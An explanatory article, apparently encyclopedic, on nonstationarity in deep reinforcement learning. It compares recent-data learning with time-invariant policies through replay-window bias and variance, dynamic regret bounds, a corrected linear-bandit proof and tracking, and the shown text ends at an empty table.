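# Recent-data learning and time-invariant policies in nonstationary deep reinforcement learning

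## What changes during training, and the two ways to respond

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Deep reinforcement learning does this with neural networks. Most of the standard theory assumes that the world's rules stay fixed, but they often change while the program is still learning, as when a robot's motor weakens, traffic shifts, or an opponent finds a new strategy. Even in a fixed world, the program's own improvement changes the data it learns from. Such change in the process that generates the data is called nonstationarity.

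A designer can have the program keep relearning from its newest experience, or have it use experience from many periods to learn one fixed rule that works in all of them. Which is better depends on what changes, whether it changes back, and how the designer measures performance.

### Agents, rewards and stored experience

In reinforcement learning, a learner called the agent acts on an environment. At each step the agent observes a state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a numerical reward $r$ and arrives in a new state $s'$. The usual formal model is the Markov decision process. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the field by Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2020), defines it by sets of states and actions, transition probabilities $p(s'|s,a)$, a reward function $r(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only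 on the present state and action.

A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for a policy with a high expected return, the sum of future rewards in which later ones count for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The value function $v_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the agent follows $\pi$. Learners usually estimate it by bootstrapping. Before the full return is known, they move their estimate $V(s)$ toward $r + \gamma V(s')$, which is the observed reward plus the discounted current estimate of the next state's value.

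A transition is the record of a single step, $(s, a, r, s')$. Many agents store their transitions in a replay buffer and train on samples from it, so they use each one several times. In *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay*, Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) describe the common form as a fixed-size buffer, often of a million transitions, in which each new transition overwrites the oldest. Training from a buffer is off-policy learning, because earlier versions of the policy produced much of the data. On-policy learning uses only data from the current policy and discards it after one or a few updates.

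### Where the change comes from

Any part of the environment can change. Khetarpal and colleagues classify changes by scope and driver. Scope is which components vary over time (rewards, transition probabilities, what the agent can observe, or the actions available to it). Driver is what causes the change. Passive change happens whatever the agent does, like weather, while active change depends on the agent's actions, as when a robot wears out its joints. A regime is a period in which dynamics and rewards stay the same. Researchers often build experiments as a sequence of tasks, each with its own regime.

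When an opponent changes its policy, an agent's environment changes even though the rules of the game stay the same. In rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, playing paper scores an average of 0.4 per round against an opponent that plays rock 60% of the time and the other two 20% each. If the opponent switches to playing scissors 60% of the time and the other two 20% each, the average for paper falls to −0.4. Khetarpal and colleagues describe the general case, in which the rewards and transitions that one agent experiences are averages over the other agents' policies, so they stay fixed only while those policies do.

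One can also describe the same situation as a stationary process that the agent only partly observes. Adding the variable that determines the current rules (the context) to the state makes the process stationary, but the agent doesn't see that variable. Khetarpal and colleagues show that any process with changing rewards or transitions has an exact equivalent of this kind, with time itself as the hidden variable. This equivalence doesn't make learning easy, because time never repeats. Past experience helps predict what comes next only if the hidden variable has some structure, such as a few contexts that recur.

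Then there is the agent itself. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list three main sources of change that operate even in a stationary environment:

- The distribution of states moves as the policy improves. A random policy stays near its starting point, while a better one reaches states that the network has never met.
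- The true value function moves with the policy, since the same state is worth more to an agent that will act well from there.
- Bootstrapped targets move even when the policy doesn't.

The last of these is the least obvious. For example, suppose a corridor has two cells, A and then B, with a reward of 1 for stepping from B to the exit, $\gamma = 0.9$, and all estimates starting at 0. On the first pass, the target for A is $0 + 0.9 \times 0 = 0$. Once the estimate for B has reached 1, the target for A is 0.9, even though neither the corridor nor the agent's behaviour has changed.

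The first source changes the network's inputs, and the other two change its correct outputs. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes virtual drift, which brings new inputs but leaves old outputs correct, from real drift, which makes old outputs wrong. It classes the change produced by an agent's own learning as mainly virtual, because the best action in a given situation stays the same. That is right about the best action, but a network that estimates values also faces real drift, because the correct output for the same state keeps changing.

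### Two ways for a sample to be out of date

A stored transition can be stale because the environment has changed since it was collected, or because the policy has. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Thompson and Konidaris, 2026) uses the first sense, in which a transition is stale when the regime that produced it differs from the current one. Fedus and colleagues measure staleness relative to the policy, counting a transition's age as the number of network updates since the agent collected it. At the usual settings, with a million stored transitions and one update every four steps, the oldest data come from the policy as it was 250,000 updates ago. They call age a loose proxy for this kind of staleness, because a policy that cycles among a few behaviours may have produced old data that look just like its current data.

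If only the policy has changed, a stored transition is still a true record of what the world does after action $a$ in state $s$, but the data contain too many of the situations and choices that the old policy favoured. Q-learning, a standard off-policy method, can still use the transition because its target, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, uses the best next action under the current estimate and ignores what the old policy did next. Here $Q(s,a)$ estimates the return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. If the environment has changed, $r$ and $s'$ may themselves be wrong, and no choice of $a'$ can correct them, so off-policy methods address only the staleness caused by a change in policy.

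Stored data can become outdated because the environment changed or because the policy changed, and either can happen without the other. If an agent has stopped learning when the rules change, its data still come from its current policy but no longer describe the environment. An agent that learns for a month in a fixed world has old data that are still accurate but were collected by outdated policies. When an old regime returns, its transitions become accurate again, even though the policy that collected them is older than ever. "Recent" can likewise mean collected since the environment last changed or collected by something close to the current policy.

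Policy staleness can hurt performance even when the environment doesn't change. Fedus and colleagues trained an agent called Rainbow on 14 Atari games, whose rules never change, with a buffer of a million transitions. Median performance was 57% lower when the oldest policy in the buffer was 2.5 million updates old instead of 250,000. The agent with older data also collected a tenth as many new transitions per update, so age doesn't explain the whole drop. But *Policy as Data* (2026) reports that, in tests on simulated robots, training on the current round's labels alone was never the best setting, because so few samples give a noisy estimate.

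Methods that confuse the two kinds can perform very badly. Prioritised replay samples transitions more often when their value estimates are further from their targets. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* that once the agent has adapted to a new environment, the transitions with the largest errors are often obsolete, so the method replays what it should drop. They changed the friction and joint damping of a simulated running robot midway through training. With no change, prioritised replay earned a reward of about 11,835 per episode, and their own method, which estimates how far the environmental change has moved each value, earned about 11,895. After the largest change, prioritised replay earned 5,204 and their method earned 9,856.

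### Four patterns of change

How long environmental staleness lasts depends on the pattern of change. Most of the experiments involve one of four patterns, and Yang and colleagues built versions of all four with a simulated two-legged walker.

If the environment does not change, no transition becomes environmentally stale, however old it is. A permanent change, such as a motor that drops to half strength and stays there, makes all earlier data permanently stale. Recurrence is the return of an earlier regime after a different one. For example, if the motor alternates between full and half strength, old data become stale and later become accurate again. Under gradual drift, as when the ground slowly becomes more slippery, data gradually become less accurate, with no clear boundary.

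Change can be both gradual and recurring. *Tracking Drift* (2026) includes tests in which a robot's body mass jumps to somewhere between 0.7 and 1.3 times its normal value, slides steadily across that range, or swings through it in a sine wave. The sine wave is both gradual and recurring. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) studies the same combination, using a hidden variable that roughly follows a noisy sine wave and so revisits earlier values. How fast the environment changes is a separate question from whether it returns to earlier conditions, and the age of the data doesn't settle either one. In their survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, Run and Ding (2026) argue that evidence is not invalid merely because it is old, or valid merely because it is recent. They also ask whether the agent can observe the change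 or has to infer it from its effects, a distinction that turns out to matter a good deal.

### Two responses and three scores

Recent-data learning means updating the agent only, or mostly, on its newest experience. On-policy methods do this by construction. An agent with a replay buffer can do it by using a recency window, which limits training to a fixed number of the newest transitions.

A time-invariant policy is a fixed rule that maps what the agent observes and remembers to its actions, and is meant to work in every period without retraining. A policy with memory can still detect that conditions have changed and act differently, without changing its parameters.

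*To Retain or to Adapt?* (Lanzillota, Samiei and colleagues, 2026) studies two learning objectives similar to these responses. One trains on the current task alone, and the other on the average over all tasks seen so far. The paper treats them as two ends of a single scale, each with its own assumption about the future. Training on all tasks so far makes sense if future tasks will come from the same distribution as past ones, while training on the current task alone doesn't depend on that assumption.

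A small example shows why it's hard to say which response did better. Khetarpal and colleagues mention a taxi-driving agent whose conditions repeat with the time of day. In the simpler example used here, a taxi crosses a river by one of three routes, and the earnings per trip are invented.

| Route | Bridge open | Bridge closed | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Back streets | 3 | 9 | 6 |
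| Ring road | 8 | 7 | 7.5 |

The bridge was open for a while, then closed for equally long, and is still closed. The recent-data learner now takes the back streets. A fixed policy that can't tell whether the bridge is open does best by taking the ring road.

The recent-data learner earns more current reward than the time-invariant policy, 9 to 7. According to Cossu and colleagues, researchers on data streams usually measure current performance, by testing the learner on each new item just before it trains on that item.

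The order reverses when policies are scored by average reward over all regimes met so far. Across both regimes, the current ring-road policy averages 7.5 and the current back-streets policy averages 6. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives this average as a common benchmark summary, $A_i = \frac{1}{i}\sum_{j=1}^{i} p_{i,j}$, where $p_{i,j}$ is performance on task $j$ after training on tasks 1 to $i$. The formula weights every task equally, however briefly it lasted. If the regimes are weighted by time instead, the back streets win on this score too once the bridge is closed for more than five-sevenths of the time.

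Now the bridge reopens, and the score is reward when an old regime returns. The ring road earns 8 from the first trip. Suppose the recent-data learner needs 20 trips at 3 before it is back on the motorway at 10. Its total catches up with the ring road's after 70 trips, so the winner depends on how long the bridge stays open. It also depends on what counts as recovery. Run and Ding propose measuring the time until an agent reaches a chosen fraction of the best possible reward. At 80% the fixed policy recovers at once and the learner after 20 trips, but at 90% the fixed policy never recovers at all. (Dynamic regret, the reward lost relative to the best policy for each moment, needs no such threshold.)

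Researchers usually describe this conflict in terms of stability and plasticity. Pan and colleagues define stability as the ability to maintain performance on earlier tasks while learning new ones, and plasticity as the ability to learn new tasks after training on earlier ones. Too little stability results in catastrophic forgetting, where training on later conditions sharply reduces performance on earlier ones. Khetarpal and colleagues describe the dilemma as a tension between prioritizing recent experience and prioritizing past experience. The two descriptions are similar, but recency doesn't guarantee plasticity, because a network can train only on new data and still learn little from it. High stability can also hide lost performance. The taxi that always takes the ring road forgets nothing, but it gives up 2 on every trip while the bridge is open, and a measure of forgetting doesn't include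 that loss.

Memory reduces the conflict. Suppose the taxi follows a fixed rule of keeping to its present route while that route pays at least 9, and otherwise swapping between the motorway and the back streets. It takes the wrong route for one trip at each change of regime and then earns the maximum, so the rule beats the ring road whenever regimes last four trips or more. The rule works this well because the invented earnings have no noise. With noisy earnings, the taxi would need several trips to tell a closed bridge from bad luck. A learner that sees only the newest regime also can't learn the rule from its data, because they contain no change of regime.

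Khetarpal and colleagues propose choosing among the scores by weighting past and present experience in proportion to how well each represents the future. A taxi agent should train for both regimes if a bridge closes every evening, but for the back streets if the bridge has collapsed. Usually the agent has to decide how much old data to keep without knowing which case it is in.

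## How much past data to use: bias, variance and regret

An agent faces a trade-off over old data even when it knows exactly how much its environment has changed. Data from before a change bias its estimates, pushing them in a consistent direction away from the current true values. Discarding those data leaves fewer samples, so random noise affects the estimates more. One can calculate how large a single change must be before discarding old data is better than keeping them, and how long a window of recent data the agent should use if the environment keeps changing.

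### After a single change

Yang and colleagues reduce the problem to estimating one number that describes the current dynamics, such as how strongly a motor responds to a command. The agent has $n_o$ observations from the old regime and $n_f$ from the new one, all with noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The true value in the old regime differs from the current one by $M$. The agent averages each group, then gives the old average a weight $\beta$ and the new average a weight $1-\beta$. Its expected squared error is

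$$E(\beta) = \beta^2 M^2 + \beta^2\frac{\sigma^2}{n_o} + (1-\beta)^2\frac{\sigma^2}{n_f}$$

The term with $M$ is the squared bias, and the other two are the noise left in each average. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight on the old data:

$$\beta^* = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{n_f}{n_o} + \dfrac{n_f M^2}{\sigma^2}}$$

As $M$ grows, this weight falls towards zero without reaching it, so in principle even badly outdated data should get a little weight. For example, with $\sigma^2 = 1$, 900 old observations and 100 new ones, $\beta^*$ is 0.9 if nothing has changed, which means averaging all 1,000 observations equally. It falls to 0.73 at $M = 0.05$ and 0.10 at $M = 0.3$.

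An agent rarely knows $M$ well enough to calculate $\beta^*$. The usual choice is cruder, between sampling uniformly from the whole buffer and sampling only from a recency window. Suppose that a fraction $\rho$ of all $N$ stored observations is stale, and a fraction $\rho_w$ of the newest $w$. The squared error is then $\rho^2M^2 + \sigma^2/N$ with the full history and $\rho_w^2M^2 + \sigma^2/w$ with the window. The two are equal at

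$$M^* = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1/w - 1/N}{\rho^2 - \rho_w^2}}$$

and the window is better above that. With a window of 100 in the example, $\rho$ is 0.9 and $\rho_w$ is 0, so $M^* = \sqrt{0.009/0.81}$, or about 0.105.

| Squared error | Full history | Newest 100 | Best weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| $M = 0.05$ | 0.0030 | 0.0100 | 0.0027 |
| $M = 0.105$ | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0055 |
| $M = 0.3$ | 0.0739 | 0.0100 | 0.0090 |
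| $M = 0.3$, and the old regime has just returned | 0.0019 | 0.1000 | 0.0011 |

So the agent should keep all the data at $M = 0.05$ and discard the old data at $M = 0.3$. The threshold between these choices is low, about a tenth of the standard deviation of a single observation, because averaging 1,000 observations removes so much noise that even a small bias soon exceeds what remains. Near the threshold, the best weighting of old and new data nearly halves the error of either choice.

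The window's advantage after a permanent change is also temporary. Its error stays at 0.01 however long the new regime lasts, because it keeps discarding data that are still valid. At $M = 0.3$, the full history's error falls to the same level after about 1,850 new observations, as the old ones become a smaller share of the total. By then, an agent that discarded the old data once and kept everything afterwards would have an error of about 0.0005.

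In the last row of the table, the old regime returns just after the agent has collected its 100 new observations. The window now contains only data from the wrong regime, and its error rises from 0.01 to 0.10. Only a tenth of the full history comes from that regime, and its error is about 0.002. The threshold $M^*$ no longer exists, because it requires the full history to contain a larger share of stale data than the window. A larger change now makes the window worse, a reversal that Yang and colleagues also found in their robot simulations.

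They note that this model leaves out policy updates, nonlinear networks and the shifting mix of states that a learning agent visits. The model also describes the error at only one moment, whereas an agent in a changing world has to keep choosing for as long as it runs.

### Measuring change and loss over a whole run

Comparing strategies over a whole run requires measures of how much the world changes and how much reward the agent loses. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) uses a pair of measures that much of the later theory adopts. The setting is the multi-armed bandit, a problem with $K$ actions (called arms) and no states. Each arm $k$ gives a random reward between 0 and 1, whose mean $\mu_t^k$ may change at any step $t$. The agent observes only the reward of the arm it picks.

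The variation budget $B$ limits the total change over a run of $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \max_k \left|\mu_{t+1}^k - \mu_t^k\right| \le B$$

The largest change in any arm's mean reward at each step, summed over all steps, can't exceed a budget $B$. Within that budget, the rewards can change in any way. Besbes and colleagues illustrate a budget of 3 with one environment that drifts throughout the run and another that changes only in the first third.

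Dynamic regret is the reward lost relative to a comparator that always picks the best arm of the moment:

$$\text{Regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_k \mu_t^k \;-\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t^{a_t}\right]$$

where $a_t$ is the arm that the agent picks. Theorists usually bound the regret in the worst world that the budget allows. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer.

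An older measure, static regret, compares the agent with the single best fixed action in hindsight. In the taxi example, with the bridge open half the time, the ring road is the best fixed route, so a taxi that always takes it has no static regret. But its dynamic regret is 2 on every trip, since it earns 8 when the motorway would pay 10 and 7 when the back streets would pay 9. Besbes and colleagues point out that the gap between the two measures can grow in proportion to $T$, so low static regret does not guarantee low dynamic regret. Much of the theory that favours recent data is therefore based on dynamic regret, a measure on which a fixed choice does badly.

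### The best window under continuing change

Suppose that the agent estimates each arm's reward from the newest $w$ steps. At any moment, the estimate can be off by at most the total change within the window. Each change stays in the window for $w$ steps, so over the whole run the agent pays for it at most $w$ times, and the total cost of drift is about $wB$. The noise in an average of $w$ observations is about $1/\sqrt{w}$, which costs about $T/\sqrt{w}$ over $T$ steps. Leaving out constants and the number of arms,

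$$\text{Regret}(w) \approx wB + \frac{T}{\sqrt{w}}$$

Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2019), in *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity*, made this argument for a broader class of bandits, where it later needed correcting. A longer window raises the cost of drift and lowers the cost of noise. The two are equal at $w = (T/B)^{2/3}$, and the regret is then about $2B^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. (The exact minimum is at 0.63 times this window and improves the total by only about 5%.)

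In a run of a million steps with $B = 1$, the best window is about 10,000 steps. Drift and noise each add about 10,000 to the regret, for a total of 20,000, or 2% of the maximum possible reward. With $B = 1{,}000$, an average change of 0.001 per step, the best window is about 100 steps and the total regret is 200,000. Increasing $B$ by a factor of 1,000 therefore shortens the window by a factor of 100 and multiplies the regret by 10.

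A wrong guess about $B$ can make the regret bound much worse, especially if the guess is too low. An agent that uses the 100-step window when $B$ is really 1 has a bound of about 100,000, five times the best. If it uses the 10,000-step window when $B$ is really 1,000, the drift term alone is ten million, which exceeds the total reward available, so the bound guarantees nothing. Some methods tune the window during the run without knowing $B$.

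In the worst case, no method can beat the $T^{2/3}$ rate. Besbes and colleagues prove this by dividing time into blocks of length $L$. In each block, one randomly chosen arm has a mean reward of $1/2 + \varepsilon$ and the others have a mean of $1/2$. If $\varepsilon$ is about $1/\sqrt{L}$, the agent can't reliably find the good arm before the block ends. In one of their illustrations, each block has 16 pulls and $\varepsilon = 1/4$. With two arms and eight pulls of each, the difference between the observed averages has a standard error of about 0.23, nearly as large as the gap between the true means. The agent therefore loses about $\varepsilon L = \sqrt{L}$ in each block and $T/\sqrt{L}$ overall. The shortest blocks that the budget allows are about $(T/B)^{2/3}$ long, which is also the best window length.

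By comparison, regret in a bandit that never changes can be of order $\sqrt{T}$, or about 1,000 over a million steps. If $B$ grows in proportion to $T$, regret does too, and no agent can bring its average regret per step down to zero.

How the agent forgets makes little difference in this setting. Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, show that the agent reaches the best possible order of regret whether it clears its data at regular intervals, uses a sliding window or gradually discounts old observations.

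The variation budget $B$ doesn't distinguish a return to an old regime from a move to a new one. When the bridge closes, the motorway's earnings fall by 8, and when it reopens they rise by 8. Each change uses as much of the budget as a change of the same size to a regime the taxi has never seen. Remembering old regimes helps when the agent can recognise one faster than it can relearn it, as the taxi can in a single trip. In the two-armed version of the block world, the same two regimes keep returning, but remembering them doesn't help, because identifying the current one takes as many pulls as learning it from scratch. A worst-case bound based on $B$ covers both situations and is no tighter for the easier one.

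### When actions lead to new states

A Markov decision process adds transitions between states, so a window can fail in a way it cannot in a simple bandit. In *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020) set separate variation budgets for the rewards, $B_r$, and the transition probabilities, $B_p$. Their comparator at each moment is the best long-run average reward possible if the current rewards and transition probabilities never changed.

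Their regret bound depends on the diameter of the process, which is the largest expected number of steps from one state to another when the agent follows the fastest policy for that pair. If the diameter is small, the agent can recover quickly from being in a bad state.

The failure can occur with only two states. In each state the agent can press a red or a blue button. In one regime, red takes it to the other state and blue does nothing, and in the other regime the buttons swap roles. The true diameter is always 1, since one button always works. For a window of 400 steps in which the regime switches every 100, Cheung and colleagues construct a sequence in which the agent almost always presses the button that currently does nothing. In each state it presses blue 101 times and moves once, and presses red 99 times and never moves, so it estimates that crossing takes 101 steps. If the window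 and the regimes are twice as long, the estimate is 201, so the estimated diameter grows in proportion to the window.

If the data had covered both buttons evenly over time, each button would seem to work half the time, and crossing would seem to take two steps. But the agent's choices determine when it collects data about each button, so its model combines observations from different times into an environment that never existed. An agent that believes the other state is a hundred steps away may never go there for a reward. The sequence is contrived, but it rules out any general guarantee for the naive window.

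The remedy in the 2020 paper is extra optimism. Algorithms of this type keep a set of transition models that fit the data, and plan with whichever model promises the most reward. The usual set contains every distribution $\dot p$ whose distance from the windowed estimate $\hat p$ is within a margin for noise. Cheung and colleagues widen it by a constant $\eta$:

$$\left\|\dot p(\cdot|s,a) - \hat p(\cdot|s,a)\right\|_1 \le 2\sqrt{\frac{2S\log(SAT/\delta)}{N(s,a)}} + \eta$$

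Here $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the average number of actions per state, $N(s,a)$ the number of times the pair appears in the window (counted as 1 if it never does), and $\delta$ sets the permitted probability of failure. In the button example, $\eta = 0.1$ lets the agent assume that the probability of moving is at least 0.05 higher, so it never plans as if crossing took more than 20 steps, however long the window is.

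Widening has a price, since a more optimistic agent also believes more things that are false. Leaving out $S$, $A$, the diameter and constants, the main terms of the bound are

$$\frac{BW}{\eta} + \frac{T}{\sqrt{W}} + T\eta$$

where $W$ is the window and $B$ the combined budget. The last term is the cost of false optimism. The first covers the times when even the widened set excludes the true transitions. That happens only if the world has moved by more than $\eta$ within the window, and the budget allows only so many such moves. The best choices are $\eta = \sqrt{BW/T}$ and $W = \sqrt{T/B}$. In full, the dynamic regret is at most of order

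$$D_{\max}(B_r + B_p + 1)^{1/4}S^{2/3}A^{1/2}T^{3/4}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $D_{\max}$ is the largest diameter that the process has at any time. In a million steps with $B = 1$, the best window is now about 1,000 steps instead of 10,000, and the regret is about 32,000 times the omitted factors. If the world changes only a few times, and abruptly, the naive window does better than this, because most windows then contain no change at all.

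### A correction to the theory

In a drifting linear bandit, the reward of an action is a weighted sum of its features, and the unknown weights change over time. The agent estimates the weights by regression on recent data, so what it learns about one action helps it predict the rewards of others. Researchers at first believed that sliding windows were optimal here too. The 2019 paper by Cheung and colleagues reported that they achieve regret of order $d^{2/3}B^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, where $d$ is the number of features, and proved that no method could do better.

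Touati and Vincent (2020), in *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes*, found an error in the proof of the upper bound, which three other papers had reproduced. The proof assumed that drift can't cause an error in the estimated weights larger than the total change in the true weights within the window. That is true of a simple average but not of a regression. Suppose two features have true weights 0.50 and 0. The agent tries an action with features (1, 0.1) and earns 0.50. The first weight then drifts to 0.55, and the agent tries an action with features (1, 0) and earns 0.55. The only weights that fit both results are 0.55 and −0.5, so a drift of 0.05 in the first weight has caused an error of 0.5 in the second, whose true value is still 0.

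The corrected analysis multiplies the drift term by a factor of order $\sqrt{dw}$. Balancing $d^{1/2}Bw^{3/2}$ against $dT/\sqrt{w}$ then gives a best regret bound of $d^{7/8}B^{1/4}T^{3/4}$. The optimal window shrinks from about $(T/B)^{2/3}$ to about $(T/B)^{1/2}$, ignoring $d$. The same change occurs when moving from bandits to Markov decision processes, in both cases because the agent combines data from different moments.

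Touati and Vincent report that the mistake in the 2019 paper has since been acknowledged, and that its proof now assumes orthogonal actions, so that data on one action don't affect the estimates for another. They also report that Wei and Luo (2021) reached the $T^{2/3}$ rate with a different method. Their algorithm runs copies of an ordinary learner for different lengths of time on a randomised schedule, and uses them to detect when the world has changed. This rate is therefore attainable in linear problems, but the corrected proof doesn't show that forgetting at a steady rate attains it.

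### Learned models and policies

Robots have continuous states, so their agents can't keep a separate estimate for each one. Iten, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics*, analyse agents that learn a smooth model of the dynamics with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives both a prediction and a measure of its own uncertainty. The agent trains either on the newest $p$ episodes or on everything since its last reset, with a reset every $p$ episodes. One bound covers both. Over $N$ episodes with a variation budget $P$, the regret is of order

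$$N\sqrt{\frac{\gamma_p^3}{p}} + \gamma_p\, p^{3/2} P$$

where $\gamma_p$ measures how much there is to learn about the dynamics from $p$ episodes, and often grows only logarithmically. If one ignores $\gamma_p$, this is the same trade-off as in the corrected linear bandit. With 10,000 episodes and $P = 1$, the best $p$ is about 100, and each term is about 1,000. An agent that keeps everything has a noise term of only 100 but a drift term of a million. In general, the bound for the full history grows more slowly than $N$ only if there is no drift at all.

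An uninformative upper bound doesn't prove that keeping all past data fails, but there is reason to expect problems. A Gaussian process's uncertainty depends on where the agent has collected data, not on what it observed there. Old data from a state therefore keep the model's uncertainty about that state low, even if the dynamics have since changed. An agent that explores where its model is uncertain then has no reason to revisit that state.

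The experiments are consistent with this. Iten and colleagues gradually halved the maximum force available to a simulated pendulum, starting at episode 10. The agent with the full history never adapted, and its regret kept growing linearly, while the windowed and reset agents recovered. They also trained a radio-controlled car to park by sliding into place, then lowered its maximum throttle from episode 14. By episode 30, the agent with resets could park, but the one with the full history couldn't. In the neural-network versions, the agents that discard old data also move their weights a fifth of the way towards fresh random values at set intervals, which may explain some of their advantage. All these tests involve a permanent loss of power, and Iten and colleagues leave cyclic change for future work.

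An agent that stores no old transitions can still carry the past in its parameters. In *Natural Policy Gradient for Average Reward Non-Stationary RL*, Jali, Pathak and colleagues (2025) study a method that updates its policy directly from each new step. They use the learning rate to control how fast the agent forgets, and periodically reset the policy to uniformly random choices so that the agent retries neglected actions. Their regret bound is of order $B^{1/6}T^{5/6}$.

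Deep networks also learn their own features, which most of this theory assumes the agent has from the start. Cheng, Yang and Liang (2023), in *Provably Efficient Algorithm for Nonstationary Low-Rank MDPs*, allow the features to be unknown and to change. Their model error again has two parts, the variation within the window and a term that shrinks as the sample grows. When neither the variation budget nor the window is known in advance, their average loss per round falls only as $K^{-1/6}$ over $K$ rounds, for a total loss of order $K^{5/6}$.

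| Setting | Method | Growth of regret bound | One million steps, $B = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit with separate arms (Wei and Srivastava) | Window, reset or discount | $B^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | 10,000 |
| Linear bandit (Touati and Vincent) | Window | $B^{1/4}T^{3/4}$ | 32,000 |
| Finite Markov decision process (Cheung and colleagues) | Window with widening | $B^{1/4}T^{3/4}$ | 32,000 |
| Finite Markov decision process (Jali and colleagues) | Policy gradient with resets | $B^{1/6}T^{5/6}$ | 100,000 |

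The last column leaves out constants and problem sizes, so it can be used to compare rates of growth but not to predict losses. The slower rates are partly due to the limits of what researchers have managed to prove. For finite processes that run in episodes, Mao and colleagues (2021) reached the $T^{2/3}$ rate with a version of Q-learning that restarts at intervals. Cheng and colleagues report that Mao and colleagues also proved a nearly matching lower bound.

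### The cost of recomputing a policy

Regret bounds measure lost reward but not computation. In *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, Papadimitriou and Peng (2023) study how much computation an agent needs to update its solution after a change, when it knows exactly what changed. They consider the smallest possible change, which moves some probability from one next state to another for a single action in a single state. In the worst case, even approximately updating the optimal value takes time nearly proportional to the size of the whole problem, close to $S \times A \times H$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode.

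The result assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis, a widely accepted conjecture that certain logic problems cannot be solved much faster than by trying every possibility. If it holds, checking whether any set in one list of $n$ sets contains a set from another list of $n$ sets takes close to $n^2$ steps. Papadimitriou and Peng build a decision process whose transitions encode sets from one list, and feed in the sets from the other list as a series of small changes. The best achievable reward is at least $H/4$ when one set contains another and at most $H/100$ otherwise. If the agent could adapt to each change with little computation, it would solve the search problem faster than the conjecture allows.

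Adding a new action is much easier than changing an existing one. A new action can only raise a state's value, so the agent can wait until the increase is large enough to matter before updating the values of other states. The work per addition then doesn't depend on the number of states. Changing an existing action can also lower values, so this shortcut doesn't work.

Papadimitriou and Peng conclude that restarting from scratch may be better than repairing an old solution. But their proof covers worst cases in processes with finitely many states, and it is an open question whether it extends to neural networks. Their result is also a reason to keep old solutions, because an agent that has stored its policy for a regime doesn't have to compute it again if that regime returns.

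### What dynamic regret leaves out

Some researchers criticize dynamic regret even as a measure of how well an agent keeps up with current conditions. Jali and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues (2023), who argue that it encourages too much exploration. Dynamic regret compares the agent with a comparator that always knows the best current action. An agent that tries to match this comparator may use many steps to gather information that goes out of date before it is useful.

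Dynamic regret counts only reward lost before step $T$, which is its more serious omission for the choice between following the present and learning across time. If earlier conditions return before then, it does include the reward lost while adapting to them. When the bridge reopens, the taxi that has to relearn the motorway earns 3 instead of 10 for 20 trips and loses 140, while the taxi that remembers both routes takes one wrong trip and loses 7.

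But suppose the bridge closes at trip 1,000 and is still closed when the count ends at trip 10,000. If both taxis take the back streets throughout, they add the same regret over those trips, although one has forgotten how to use the motorway. If the bridge reopens at trip 10,001, the forgetful taxi loses its 140 after the count has ended, so the score leaves it out. Counting to trip 11,000 would include the loss, so whether forgetting the motorway was a mistake depends on where the count stops.

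## Why a limited learner can gain by specialising in the present

A learner that is too small to represent its whole environment can gain from favouring recent data even if the environment never changes and old data stay correct, because it can devote its limited capacity to the part it is in now. Researchers call this tracking, meaning that the learner keeps adjusting to the present instead of converging to one fixed solution. *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (Sutton, Koop and Silver, 2007) demonstrated the gain in a small prediction problem and in the board game Go.

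### The Black and White problem

An agent wanders around a ring of 20 cells, of which ten in a row are black and the other ten white. At each step it either moves to a random neighbouring cell or looks at the colour of the cell it is in. It has to predict how likely the next look is to show black, and it has only one adjustable number, $w$, to do it with:

$$y = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w}}$$

After each look, the agent updates $w \leftarrow w + \alpha(z-y)$, where $z$ is 1 for black and 0 for white, and the step size $\alpha$ controls how far one observation moves the prediction. The loss on each look is the negative natural log of the probability the agent had given to the colour it saw.

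Half of all looks show black, so the best fixed prediction is $y = 0.5$, which gives a loss of 0.69 per look. A learner that gradually reduces its step size converges to this prediction. An agent that keeps $\alpha$ at 4 and starts from $w = 0$ raises its prediction of black to 0.88 after one black look and to 0.92 after a second. If the next look is also black, the loss is 0.08. If it is white, the loss is 2.56, but that single look lowers the prediction of black to 0.23. At a confidence of 0.92, the agent has a lower average loss than the fixed prediction as long as fewer than about a quarter of looks show a change of colour. Changes are rarer than that, because only one move in ten crosses a boundary.

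Koop (2008) measured the loss for a wide range of step sizes and describes the experiments in full in the thesis *Investigating Experience*. The table gives the best result for each frequency of looking. The last column is calculated for an agent that never changes its parameters but remembers the last colour it saw.

| Chance of looking at each step | Best fixed prediction | Best tracker | Fixed rule that remembers the last colour |
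|---|---|---|---|
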